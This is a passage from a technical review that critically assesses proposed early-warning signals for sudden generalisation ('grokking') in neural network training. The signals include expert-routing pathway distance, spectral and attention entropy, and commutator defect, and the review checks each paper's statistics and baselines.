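The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the fall in distance within domains. The distance between maths and code samples fluctuated without a clear trend, so the fall wasn't just a general change in routing. It remained when they changed the 70% cutoff or the definition of memorised. It also had little to do with how evenly the model spread each input's weight over experts, which explained only about 6% of the variation in distance across 141,530 pairs of samples.

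### Why the correlations do not show a warning

The main evidence for the two measures is their correlation with test accuracy across checkpoints. The table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlations.

| Domain | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
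| Organic chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

Li and colleagues calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the correlations can't show whether the pathways changed before the rise, as a precursor would have to. The abstract of the first version says the measures have the "ability to predict" generalisation. The later version describes tracking and monitoring it, which is closer to the evidence.

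The number of checkpoints was also very small. If two measurements put *n* checkpoints in the same order, except that one of them has a tie, their rank correlation is

√(1 − 6/(*n*³ − *n*)).

This gives 0.9487 for four checkpoints, 0.9747 for five and 0.9856 for six. The published rank correlations include exactly these values, with 0.9487 for maths and chemistry, 0.9747 for commonsense and 0.9856 for code. The correlations for maths and chemistry therefore seem to use four checkpoints each. For code, the rank correlations for the losses fit five checkpoints instead of six, so the comparison with loss may not use the same checkpoints.

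With only four checkpoints, chosen because accuracy was rising, anything that changes steadily will correlate strongly with accuracy. The number of training steps would correlate with it about as strongly as the pathway measures do. A fairer test would be to check whether larger changes in pathways between consecutive checkpoints go with larger gains in accuracy, but four checkpoints give only three such changes.

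The comparison also puts training loss at a disadvantage. The study focuses on samples whose loss has stopped changing, and such a loss can hardly track changes in anything else. Du and colleagues used the average loss over all training text and found that it tracked performance closely.

The timing in the maths groups is the strongest evidence that pathway distance could give a warning. It began to fall once the model had memorised a group, hundreds of thousands of steps before the model could solve the matching questions. But a gradual fall doesn't indicate when the jump will come, and Li and colleagues did not define a threshold for raising an alarm.

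A developer couldn't use the method during training, because it chooses samples by whether they were memorised, which depends on their loss at the final checkpoint. Recording the routing weights adds almost no overhead, but a live monitor would need a different way to choose samples.

#### A second, smaller model

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on nanoMoE, a 55-million-parameter model they trained on about 25 billion tokens. Pathway distance again fell after memorisation, and its correlations with four commonsense benchmarks ranged from −0.81 to −1.00. They say they tested all ten checkpoints, but the rank correlations are all multiples of 0.1, as they would be with five checkpoints and no ties.

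The accuracies may contain little signal. In Muennighoff and colleagues' tests, the dense one-billion-parameter Pythia model scored only 31% on ARC-Challenge, a science test on which guessing gets about 25%. A model one-twentieth that size would probably score close to guessing, yet the reported correlation for this benchmark is −1.0000. The trend in pathways seems to recur in the second model, but the evidence that it follows ability is weaker than the correlations suggest.

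### The generalisation bound

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why simpler pathways should help. They define a similarity between two inputs that is high when both use the same experts and those experts treat them alike. The similarities between all *n* training inputs form a matrix *H*, from which they calculate the effective dimension:

trace of *H*(*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹ = Σ *h*ᵢ/(*h*ᵢ + λ).

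The *h*ᵢ are the eigenvalues of *H*, λ is the regularisation strength and *I* is the identity matrix. The sum is roughly the number of independent directions in which the model can fit the data. With λ = 0.1, four eigenvalues of 1 give an effective dimension of 3.6, while one eigenvalue of 4 and three of zero give 0.98.

They prove that, with high probability, the model's error on new data exceeds the best possible error by at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how badly the model's similarities suit the correct answers. The second grows with the noise in the training labels and with the effective dimension divided by *n*. More overlap between pathways tends to lower the effective dimension, which reduces the second term.

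The proof assumes that the router is fixed, only the experts learn, and the experts are so wide that their weights barely move from their random starting values. It also treats learning as regression with random noise in the labels. The bound can therefore be used to compare two fixed routers, but it doesn't describe a router that changes during pretraining, as the one in the experiments does.

A lower effective dimension also does not guarantee better generalisation. A router that sent every input to the same experts would tend to have a low effective dimension, but its similarities might suit the task badly and increase the first term. Li and colleagues tested part of the theory on artificial data with 16 experts and frozen random routers, and found that pathway distance rose with effective dimension. This supports the link between those two quantities, but does not show that either is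 linked to a sudden gain in ability.

### What changing pathways may reflect

Overlapping pathways don't necessarily mean that the model has found a shared method for related problems, because two inputs can use the same expert for different reasons. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), in the last layer of OLMoE, the features that best predict when an expert is used fall into an average of 10.8 unrelated clusters per expert.

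Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) give a simpler account of expert routing in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A router only multiplies the model's internal representation of an input by a matrix, so it sends inputs with similar representations to similar sets of experts. Wang et al. confirmed this in five pretrained models. In deeper layers, the routers sent even inputs with unrelated meanings to nearly the same experts.

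If they are right, pathway distance is a coarse measure of representational similarity, which researchers could measure directly, including in dense models. Li and colleagues propose "virtual pathways" for dense models as future work, but representational similarity would be an obvious baseline to test first.

Pathway consistency could also change for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Most mixture-of-experts models, including OLMoE, add a load-balancing loss to keep the router from overusing a few experts. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained two versions of a billion-parameter model, one with this loss and one with a different balancing method. The average similarity between the vectors of different experts in a layer was around 0.6 with the loss and around 0.2 without it. If the vectors grow more alike during training, the weighted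 averages behind pathway consistency will shift even if every token keeps the same experts. Ahrac and colleagues did not study pathway consistency, so this possible explanation still needs to be tested.

If memorisation strongly affected routing, the effect should be clearest in models trained on the same data many times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) studied such models and found that repetition only slightly increased routing stability and expert specialisation at the end of training. These measures differ from pathway distance, but the result gives little reason to expect memorisation to affect routing strongly.

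#### Routing entropy

Another candidate is routing entropy, which measures how evenly a layer uses its experts. *MoRE* (2026) defines it as the Shannon entropy of the experts' shares of tokens, divided by the highest value possible for that number of experts. It is 1 if all experts get the same number of tokens and falls towards 0 as the tokens concentrate on fewer experts. It can be 1 even when the router sends each token decisively to one expert, because it only measures how the tokens are spread overall. The load-balancing loss also pushes it towards 1 regardless of what the model has learned.

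Routing measures can reverse direction during training. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that a bilingual model's choice of expert quickly came to depend on the category of the input. After the eighth pass through the data, this dependence weakened and routing entropy rose. An alarm triggered by more specialised routing would have gone off much earlier than one triggered by more even routing.

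### Measuring parts of a dense model

Dense models have no experts to record, but researchers can follow individual attention heads. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) measured how much selected heads in OLMo-2-7B pushed the model towards either an answer copied from the prompt or the correct answer. The copying heads' contribution peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion. The heads that favoured the correct answer contributed almost nothing until then, reached 0.30 nats at 630 billion, dipped, and exceeded 0.6 only after 2.5 trillion.

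This measurement is closer to an ability than pathway distance is, because it concerns the answer itself. For the same reason, it is probably a tracker, and it requires a test with known answers. More promising evidence of a precursor comes from masked language models, which fill in missing words. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns matching sentence structure emerged during a sharp drop in the loss, before accuracy on a grammar benchmark improved.

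### A test of advance warning

OLMoE would allow a much finer test than one with ten checkpoints. *Output Dilution* (2026) reports that it has 244 public checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps. The test would need a carefully chosen ability, because in that paper's experiment simple classifiers could already read moral content from the outputs of individual experts with about 92% accuracy at the first checkpoint, which left no later transition to anticipate.

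Researchers could pick abilities that appear well after step 5,000, record pathway distance on related training data, and check whether the distance changes before accuracy does. They would have to choose the training samples without looking at later checkpoints. They could check for false alarms using abilities that OLMoE never acquires.

However, one training run can't show how the warning varies between seeds. The other public series would help only a little. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) analysed 43 checkpoints from OLMoE but only seven from OpenMoE and six from Instella. Training small models for the purpose would be better. In some runs, the researchers could remove the data that the ability depends on, as Howe did with repetition, so that any alarm in those runs would be false.

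Researchers would choose the alarm rule using one set of seeds, such as a 2% fall in pathway distance from its peak, and report its lead time and false alarm rate on another. They should also compare the rule with an alarm that goes off at the same step in every run. If pathway distance merely drifts downwards during training, the fixed-step alarm will do just as well. Li and colleagues trained nanoMoE on two GPUs, so many research groups should be able to afford a few dozen runs of that size.

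## Entropy as a warning signal

Researchers can also measure how a model's internal representations vary from one input to another, instead of recording routing pathways. The preprint *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such measure, spectral entropy, falls before small transformers grok, and uses its value to forecast how many steps remain until they do.

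### Entropy of attention, weights and representations

Papers on neural network training use "entropy" for several quantities. Each is Shannon's formula applied to a list of shares that add up to one, but the shares describe different things.

For attention entropy, the shares are the weights that a head gives to the tokens. For the spectral entropy of a weight matrix, they come from its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) divides each singular value by their sum and applies Shannon's formula to the results. Raising *e* to the power of this entropy gives the effective rank, roughly the number of directions the matrix uses.

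Truong and colleagues measure the spectral entropy of representations. They pass a fixed set of inputs through the network and record the *d* numbers it computes for each one just before the output layer. The inputs then form a cloud of points in *d*-dimensional space. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix are its variances along *d* perpendicular directions. If *p*ₖ is the share of the total variance along direction *k*, the spectral entropy is

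*H̃* = −(Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *d*.

Dividing by ln *d* keeps the result between 0 and 1. For four directions with variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.94 and ln 4 is 1.39, so the spectral entropy is 0.68. It would be 1 if the four shares were equal and 0 if one direction had all the variance.

The spectral entropy of a matrix and that of its outputs can change independently. A matrix that leaves its inputs unchanged has equal singular values, so its spectral entropy is as high as possible, but if all its inputs lie along one line, the spectral entropy of its outputs is 0. Like attention entropy, spectral entropy is calculated without the correct answers, so it can't show whether the variance lies along directions that help with the task.

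### Low attention entropy and unstable training

A sharp fall in attention entropy can be a sign of training failure. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy in image, speech and text models. In a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, the loss oscillated early in training while attention entropy dipped sharply. When they doubled the learning rate, attention entropy collapsed to near zero and training diverged.

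They then deliberately caused a collapse by multiplying all attention scores by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the data), attention entropy fell to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less, and the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. Only the early change made the loss surface curve too sharply for the size of the training steps.

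Zhai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on attention entropy for a given strength of the attention scores, σ. This strength depends on the size of the weights and the inputs. With 256 tokens, the maximum entropy is 5.5 nats. Their formula gives a minimum of 4.1 nats at σ = 5 but only 0.12 nats at σ = 10, so doubling σ can allow entropy to collapse almost completely.

The proposed remedy divides every weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by a single learned number. The Vision Transformer diverged under seven of eight combinations of training settings without this change, but converged under all eight with it. Because the remedy changes every linear layer, its success doesn't show that attention entropy caused the divergence.

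Zhai and colleagues say that entropy collapse and instability appear "in tandem", so attention entropy tracks instability, but they give no lead time. Attention entropy also dropped sharply in the parity experiment with sparse attention, when the model had just learned part of the task. An alarm based only on low attention entropy could therefore go off when a model is learning as well as when it is breaking down. Some developers limit the attention scores directly. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), the team behind the language model Kimi K2 used a form of clipping to keep these scores from growing too large.

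### Weight matrices that become simpler

DeMoss and colleagues used the spectral entropy of weights to study grokking in one- and two-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113. To estimate a network's complexity, they removed as much detail from its weights as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result and measured the file size. Complexity rose while the networks memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised.

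They also added the spectral entropy of the weights to the loss as a penalty, which produced the simplest networks. They say their regularisation method causes grokking, but it also includes weight decay and random noise in the weights, and networks with weight decay alone grokked too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lower spectral entropy causes generalisation.

Complexity is also hard to use as a warning. Each estimate requires a search for the best compression. When DeMoss and colleagues used less computation by only rounding the weights, they could no longer distinguish complexity's rise and fall in some of the networks with weight decay. They did not measure how far in advance the fall begins.

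### A threshold for grokking

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 128-dimensional representations to add numbers modulo 97. They used 20% of the addition table for training and defined grokking as 99% accuracy on the rest. Throughout training, they calculated spectral entropy from the same 512 training examples, and using test examples instead barely changed the result. The calculations took less than 0.05% of the training time.

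All ten seeds fitted the training data within about 500 steps and grokked after 14,360 steps on average. Spectral entropy started at about 0.78 and had fallen to 0.609 on average by the time they grokked. In a 128-dimensional space, this is equivalent to a drop from about 44 equally important directions to about 19.

Truong and colleagues propose that grokking has two phases. The weights first grow while the network memorises, and then spectral entropy falls as the network organises its representations around the structure of the task. For modular addition, that structure consists of sine and cosine waves, which a network can combine to add numbers on a circle. In five further runs, the researchers measured how closely the ten main directions of variation matched such waves. The match improved from 0.115 at the start to about 0.62 at grokking. Spectral entropy fell as the match improved,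 with an average correlation of −0.82 between the two.

This is a plausible interpretation of the fall in entropy on this task. The correlation is weaker evidence than its reported *p*-value (below 10⁻¹⁶⁸) suggests, because successive measurements in one run aren't independent and both quantities drift steadily, as with the pathway measures.

#### Whether every run crossed the threshold

Truong and colleagues report that spectral entropy fell to 0.609 or below before grokking in every run. But 0.609 is the mean entropy of the ten runs when they grokked, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. If entropy declined steadily, as they describe, a run that grokked at 0.654 can't have fallen to 0.609 first. Three of the five further runs grokked above 0.609, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654.

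Their "10 of 10" result counts a different event, a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 over five measurements, which they treat as 1,000 steps. This drop came before grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average, or about 7% of the run. They also give 1,020 steps as the gap between crossing the threshold and grokking, although a sharp drop and a threshold crossing need not happen at the same time.

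Even this short lead depends on the 99% accuracy threshold. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a similar transformer on the same addition task, using a larger share of the addition table for training. Test accuracy averaged 16% about 3,000 steps before it reached 95%, and was around 60% about 740–960 steps before that point. If accuracy rose at a similar pace in Truong and colleagues' runs, entropy dropped partway through the rise, and a simple alarm set at 10% test accuracy would have gone off earlier.

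The criterion also worked less well on a different task. Truong and colleagues trained networks from ten random seeds to combine permutations of five objects. All ten grokked, after 4,380 steps on average, but the drop came before grokking in only five. They say the detection window was less sensitive because the runs were short, with grokking within 5,400 steps. This explanation is doubtful, because a similar total fall over fewer steps should be steeper and easier to detect.

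The average entropy at grokking was 0.655 on the permutation task, so each new task needs its own threshold. Finding one requires several runs that have already grokked. The paper gives the same threshold (0.589) and the same mean grokking time (21,560 steps) for multiplication and subtraction modulo 97. Two tasks are unlikely to match exactly on both figures by chance, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

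#### What the forecast adds to a clock

To forecast how many steps remain before grokking, Truong and colleagues fitted the formula

steps left = 245,000 · (*H̃* − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before grokking, and at 0.65 about 1,260. For the run that grokked at 0.654, it would still have predicted about 1,500 more steps at the moment of grokking. Below 0.609 the formula has no real value, because it raises a negative number to the power 1.65. One of the five further runs grokked only at 0.555, so the formula would have stopped working before that run grokked.

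At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps. This is close to the average for all runs, so a forecaster could have made nearly the same prediction from that average alone. The five further runs took between 9,200 and 26,500 steps, so this first forecast would have been 45% too high for the fastest and 50% too low for the slowest.

The paper reports a mean advance warning of 12,370 steps, or 86% of the average run, measured from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking step to grokking itself. This figure isn't comparable to the lead time of an alarm, because a developer can't know that a forecast is within 20% until the run has grokked. A long warning by this measure is also easy to get by luck. A constant forecast of 13,300 steps would have been within 20% from the start for three of the five further runs.

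The mean error of 4.1% is even less informative, because it applies to the forecast made one step before grokking. A rule that always predicted grokking on the next step would be wrong almost all the time but would score nearly perfectly on this measure. The 95% prediction interval of ±6,000 steps, or about ±42% of the average grokking time, is more useful.

The formula explains 54% of the variation in remaining time. Truong and colleagues compared spectral entropy with predictors based on weight size, training accuracy and how fast entropy and weight size changed. None of the other predictors explained more than 8%. But they did not test the number of steps already taken, which is the obvious baseline because remaining time falls by one with each step.

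A rough calculation from the spread of the ten grokking times suggests that elapsed steps would explain between a third and a half of the variation. In the five further runs, one of which took more than twice as long as any other, elapsed steps would explain only about an eighth. Spectral entropy may therefore predict grokking better than elapsed steps do, especially in unusually slow runs, but the published comparison doesn't establish this.

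#### Mixing the representations

To test whether falling entropy causes grokking, Truong and colleagues tried to prevent the fall. During training, they mixed 90% of each example's representation with 10% of the next example's in the batch, and kept the first example's correct answer as the target. Half of the loss came from these mixtures and half from the original representations.

| Condition | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to grokking | Reported delay |
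|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | none |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | 5,020 |
| Mixing, with weight size matched to normal runs | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | 8,304 |

The first two means actually differ by 5,060 steps. For mixing alone, the *p*-value was 0.044 in a one-sided test, which counts only evidence for a delay. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.09. For mixing with matched weights, the *p*-value was 0.00005, so there is almost certainly some delay.

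It's less clear that entropy caused the delay. Truong and colleagues say that mixing stops the variance from concentrating, but a short calculation that is not in their paper suggests it has no such direct effect. If the paired examples are independent, the variance along every direction is multiplied by the same factor:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

The variance shares don't change, so neither does the spectral entropy. Any effect on entropy must come through what the network learns from the altered loss. Since the altered loss also trains the network to ignore interference from other examples, it could delay grokking for reasons unrelated to entropy.

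According to the paper, mixing also kept entropy from falling below 0.609. If this held in every run, all ten grokked without crossing the threshold, so crossing it isn't necessary for grokking. If some runs did cross it, mixing only delayed the drop in entropy.

To rule out weight size as an explanation, the researchers rescaled the weights during training to match the sizes seen in normal runs. But they didn't test rescaling without mixing, so the longer delay could partly come from the rescaling itself. They acknowledge that the intervention may have side effects on training and call their evidence "interventional" rather than fully causal.

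### Low entropy without grokking

The clearest false alarm comes from the same paper. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, to add numbers modulo 41. It memorised the training data within 500 steps, and its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task grokked at step 1,600.

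They conclude that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for grokking, and suggest that attention helps a network find the waves that the task requires, which the MLP's representations never matched. But attention isn't necessary for grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a two-layer MLP that grokked addition modulo 97 at step 33,000, and most of the networks in Kataria's regression grokked without attention. The failure modulo 41 may therefore be due to the training settings rather than the architecture.

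For monitoring, the size of the error matters more than the cause. An alarm set at 0.609 would have gone off in a run that showed no sign of generalising. Truong and colleagues don't report how often this happens across many failed runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

They also advise developers to abandon a run if its entropy stays more than 0.05 above the threshold for over 30,000 steps. They say this rule correctly identified every configuration that failed to grok in their MLP experiments. This claim is hard to reconcile with the MLP they describe, whose entropy fell far below the threshold.

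In any case, the fact that a signal changes before grokking is weak evidence that it predicts grokking. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examined an internal signal other than entropy in 179 runs that grokked. Memorisation also came before grokking in all 179 runs, and on average by a wider margin than the signal did. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore change before grokking.

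### Compression that continues after the transition

No independent group appears to have repeated the measurement of representation entropy. In the closest check, Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of weight matrices in their transformer. All 30 runs, each with a different seed, had memorised their training data by step 250, but the 29 that grokked did so at steps ranging from 6,500 to 21,000.

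They had to leave out the first 4,000 steps because weight decay shrank the random initial weights to about 2% of their size in that time, which lowered the effective rank whether or not a run later grokked. An alarm that responded to any fall in rank would have gone off in every run. Truong and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay, so this shrinkage could also explain part of the slow decline in their spectral entropy.

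A second, sharper fall in rank did follow grokking closely. It began about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, but in 28 of the 29 runs accuracy had already passed 10% when the fall began. The fall was steepest about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95%, however late that was. Rank also distinguished the runs that grokked, where it fell by about 60%, from those that only memorised, where it fell by 15–23%. Effective rank therefore tracks grokking in this transformer with a slight delay.

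Mehendale and Chopra also forced weight matrices to have low rank from the start. If compression caused grokking, this should have made it happen sooner. Limiting one matrix to 32 directions, more than twice as many as the finished solution needs, barely changed the average grokking time (14,350 steps, compared with 14,100 without the limit). Stricter limits delayed grokking and made it less reliable. When they limited the embedding matrix, which represents the input numbers, only 5 of 20 runs grokked.

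They limited the rank by writing the matrix as a product of two smaller ones. In the transformer, this factorization delayed grokking from 10,500 to 14,100 steps even without a rank limit, so they compared the rank-limited runs with factored runs that had no limit, instead of with normal runs. Truong and colleagues' mixing experiment lacks an equivalent control for rescaled weights.

These experiments concern weights, and representations could in principle change earlier. But Truong and colleagues' measurements also suggest that much of the change comes late. After grokking, spectral entropy fell by another 0.039 on average, at 0.000036 per step. They call this a slow refinement, but it is about three times as fast as the average decline before grokking. However, the total and the rate imply that they followed the runs for only about 1,100 steps after grokking.

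The first author, Truong Xuan Khanh, reached a similar conclusion in a later audit, *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026). In networks trained on modular arithmetic, compression of the representation lagged behind the rise in accuracy. For the embeddings, Truong puts the lag at 10,000 steps or more. In an MLP, the effective rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its final value. Any threshold taken at that moment therefore describes a representation that is still changing. Measuring at that point can even reverse the apparent effect of regularisation on complexity.

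### Spectral entropy in language models

Truong and colleagues tested nothing larger than a one-layer transformer, and they propose Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters as a next step. Existing measurements suggest that a single threshold would not work for those models. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked the effective rank of representations in OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The rank fell quickly at the start of training, rose substantially, then fell again, while the loss declined steadily.

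The early fall may be the same event Gopalani and Hu observed, when Pythia's representations became nearly parallel within a few steps. The rise coincided with the models' strongest memorisation of short word sequences. This loosely resembles the small transformers, where entropy is high during memorisation and falls later. But a warning based on the first fall would come long before most abilities appear, and the largest OLMo model may have gone through further rises and falls late in training.

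*Logic Before Language* (2026) found a similar pattern in another set of language models, but the timing and strength of the change varied by layer. Someone who chose the layer after seeing when an ability appeared could easily find one that happened to change just before it. Howe did score a spectral indicator that needs no labels, but it failed on confirmation.

The Pythia runs with different seeds would allow a better test. Researchers could fix the layer and the alarm rule in advance, then check whether models whose spectral entropy changes early also learn to copy a string early. If entropy follows the same course in every seed while the time of copying varies, developers can't use it to predict when a particular model will learn to copy.

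## Other warning signals and checks on their validity

Besides spectral entropy, researchers have proposed warning signals for grokking based on the learning curve, the finished circuit, the statistics of neurons and the shape of the loss surface. Almost all the tests use small networks and artificial tasks, so one person can do dozens of training runs, including some that never grok.

### Early proposals

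The easiest signal to obtain is the learning curve itself. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo and colleagues (2023) proposed that certain oscillations in this curve early in training mean a network will grok if training continues long enough. They detect the oscillations with a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies, and measure the strength of the slow waves. This could help a developer decide whether to keep training, but not for how long. A large learning rate can also cause oscillations, which they note do not directly lead to grokking, so these are an obvious source of false alarms.

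Another approach is to look for a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly while performance stays flat. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to research on parity tasks. For grokking, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in full how small transformers use waves to add numbers on a circle, much as 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. Each number becomes an angle, and the network can add two angles by multiplying waves, because

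cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

A trained network uses only a few wave frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues could measure how well the network performs when they keep only those frequencies in its output, and how much worse it performs when they remove them. By these measures, the network first memorises the training data, then gradually builds the circuit that uses these frequencies while test accuracy is still low, and finally removes the memorised solution.

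The growth of the circuit is a precursor, but researchers have to identify the relevant frequencies from the finished network. A less specific measure might work during training. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Sivasankar found that a measure of synchronisation between Fourier waves reached its final level an average of about 1,700 steps before grokking. Using this measure still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves, which nobody would know for a new ability.

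Clauw and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a measure that doesn't depend on the task. They distinguish redundancy, where neurons carry the same information, from synergy, where neurons carry information together that none of them carries alone. For *n* variables, they calculate the O-information:

Ω = (*n* − 2)·*H*(all) + Σ [*H*(variable *i*) − *H*(all except *i*)],

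where *H* is Shannon entropy. Three copies of the same random bit give Ω = +1 bit. Two random bits and their parity give −1 bit, because any two of the three are independent but together determine the third. A negative value therefore means that synergy dominates.

Clauw and colleagues propose an early peak in synergy as a sign that grokking will follow, but an observer can recognise a peak only after the measure has fallen from it. They also rescale the measures to between 0 and 1 in their plots, which a live monitor could not do without knowing the extremes. To find the strongest synergy, they search every combination of up to ten groups of neurons. The computation this takes rises quickly with the number of groups, and ten groups have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

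### Whether the order of two updates matters

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, uses a signal that requires no knowledge of the solution. The network takes one training step on batch A and one on batch B, then goes back and takes the same two steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect measures how far apart the two results are:

defect = distance between the two results / (length of step A × length of step B),

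where both step lengths are measured from the starting point.

Suppose the network has a single weight, now at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. A training step on batch A always raises the weight by 0.1. Batch B has a gradient of 1 + 20*w* at weight *w*, so its loss is strongly curved.

- If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.1. B's gradient there is 3, so the weight then drops by 0.3 to −0.2.
- If B comes first, its gradient is 1, so the weight moves to −0.1. A then brings it back to 0.

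The results are 0.2 apart, and dividing by 0.1 × 0.1 gives a defect of 20. If B's gradient were the same everywhere, both orders would end at 0 and the defect would be 0. The defect therefore measures how curved the loss surface is near the current weights.

Xu's alarm goes off when the median defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. In the first experiments, small transformers were trained on six operations modulo 97 and grokked four of them. In all 12 grokking runs at the main learning rate, the alarm came before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average lead of 1,117 steps, or roughly 40% of the run.

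The defect also grew for the two operations that never grokked, reaching between 30 and 50 times its starting level, far above the tenfold rise required for the alarm. In the grokking runs it eventually reached at least 513 times its starting level, but early in training the two groups overlapped. Xu therefore describes a rising defect as necessary for grokking but not sufficient to predict it.

#### SCAN and Dyck

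In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu applied the same alarm to two other tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of parentheses and reports how many are open at each position. Xu kept the threshold from modular arithmetic, which made this a fairer test than choosing a new one for each task.

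Twelve of 13 SCAN runs grokked. The alarm preceded grokking in 11 of those 12 runs and never went off in the other. It also preceded grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked. Lead times ranged from 200 steps in one Dyck run to 112,000 steps in the slowest SCAN run, where the lead time made up 97% of training.

These long lead times depend heavily on the criterion for when grokking has occurred. Xu's main criterion is test accuracy of at least 98% at three consecutive evaluations. A separate analysis of six of the runs uses the first time accuracy reaches 95%.

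| Run | Lead before sustained 98% | Lead before first reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 2,700 steps | 400 steps |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 4,200 | 1,200 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 7,300 | 800 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 5,800 | 2,300 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 5,300 | 2,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 6,200 | 1,500 |

In these Dyck runs, more than four-fifths of the average lead came after the network had already reached 95% accuracy.

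Xu counts no false positives because none of the six control runs grokked, but this doesn't show whether the warning signal appeared in any of them.

#### Comparison with a clock

An alarm set to step 1,000 in every run would have done at least as well on these tasks, coming before sustained 98% accuracy in all 12 SCAN runs and all 15 Dyck runs. Choosing step 1,000 requires hindsight, but the comparison shows that long lead times are weak evidence that a signal can predict the transition.

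Xu also reports that lead time in SCAN follows a power law:

lead = 0.149 · (grokking step)^1.18, with an *R*² of 0.990.

The clock produces almost the same law, with an exponent of 1.21 and an *R*² of 0.985 for the same 11 runs, according to a short calculation that is not in the paper. The lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so if an alarm always comes early, the lead is nearly as long as the run, whatever triggered the alarm. The formula also fails for runs longer than about 39,000 steps, because it predicts a lead longer than the entire run.

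To tell us more than the number of training steps does, the defect would have to predict which of several otherwise identical runs will grok first, and there is little evidence that it can. In three Dyck runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 200 each time, but the runs grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm grokked last and the run with the latest alarm grokked first.

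The alarm also requires extra computation, since each measurement uses five pairs of batches and four passes through the network per pair. If the batches are the same size as in training, measuring every 100 steps adds about 20% to the training computation, and measuring every 500 steps adds about 4%.

#### Raising and suppressing the defect

Xu also tried to change the defect directly. On SCAN, adding noise that raised the defect made the network grok after about 8,500 steps, which Xu describes as about 32% faster than the fastest normal run. But the fastest normal run took about 9,500 steps, so the speed-up was only about 11%. The 32% would fit a comparison with a run of 12,500 steps. In the main experiment, normal runs at the same learning rate grokked after 6,500 to 7,200 steps, sooner than the run with added noise.

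On Dyck, a single push in the direction of the defect shortened grokking from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. The same kind of push prevented grokking on SCAN within the training budget. On modular arithmetic, pushes of several sizes made no difference in 27 runs. The evidence that a larger defect speeds up grokking therefore comes mainly from Dyck.

Suppressing part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. In the arithmetic experiments, Xu restricted training to the 16 directions in which the weights had moved most in an earlier run. Full restriction prevented grokking, but so did full restriction to 16 random directions. Partial restriction to the original directions delayed grokking by 20–25%, while partial restriction to random directions had almost no effect. This supports the claim that grokking needs particular directions of movement, but it doesn't isolate the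 defect's effect, because removing part of the gradient also changes everything else the network learns.

#### Spectral concentration

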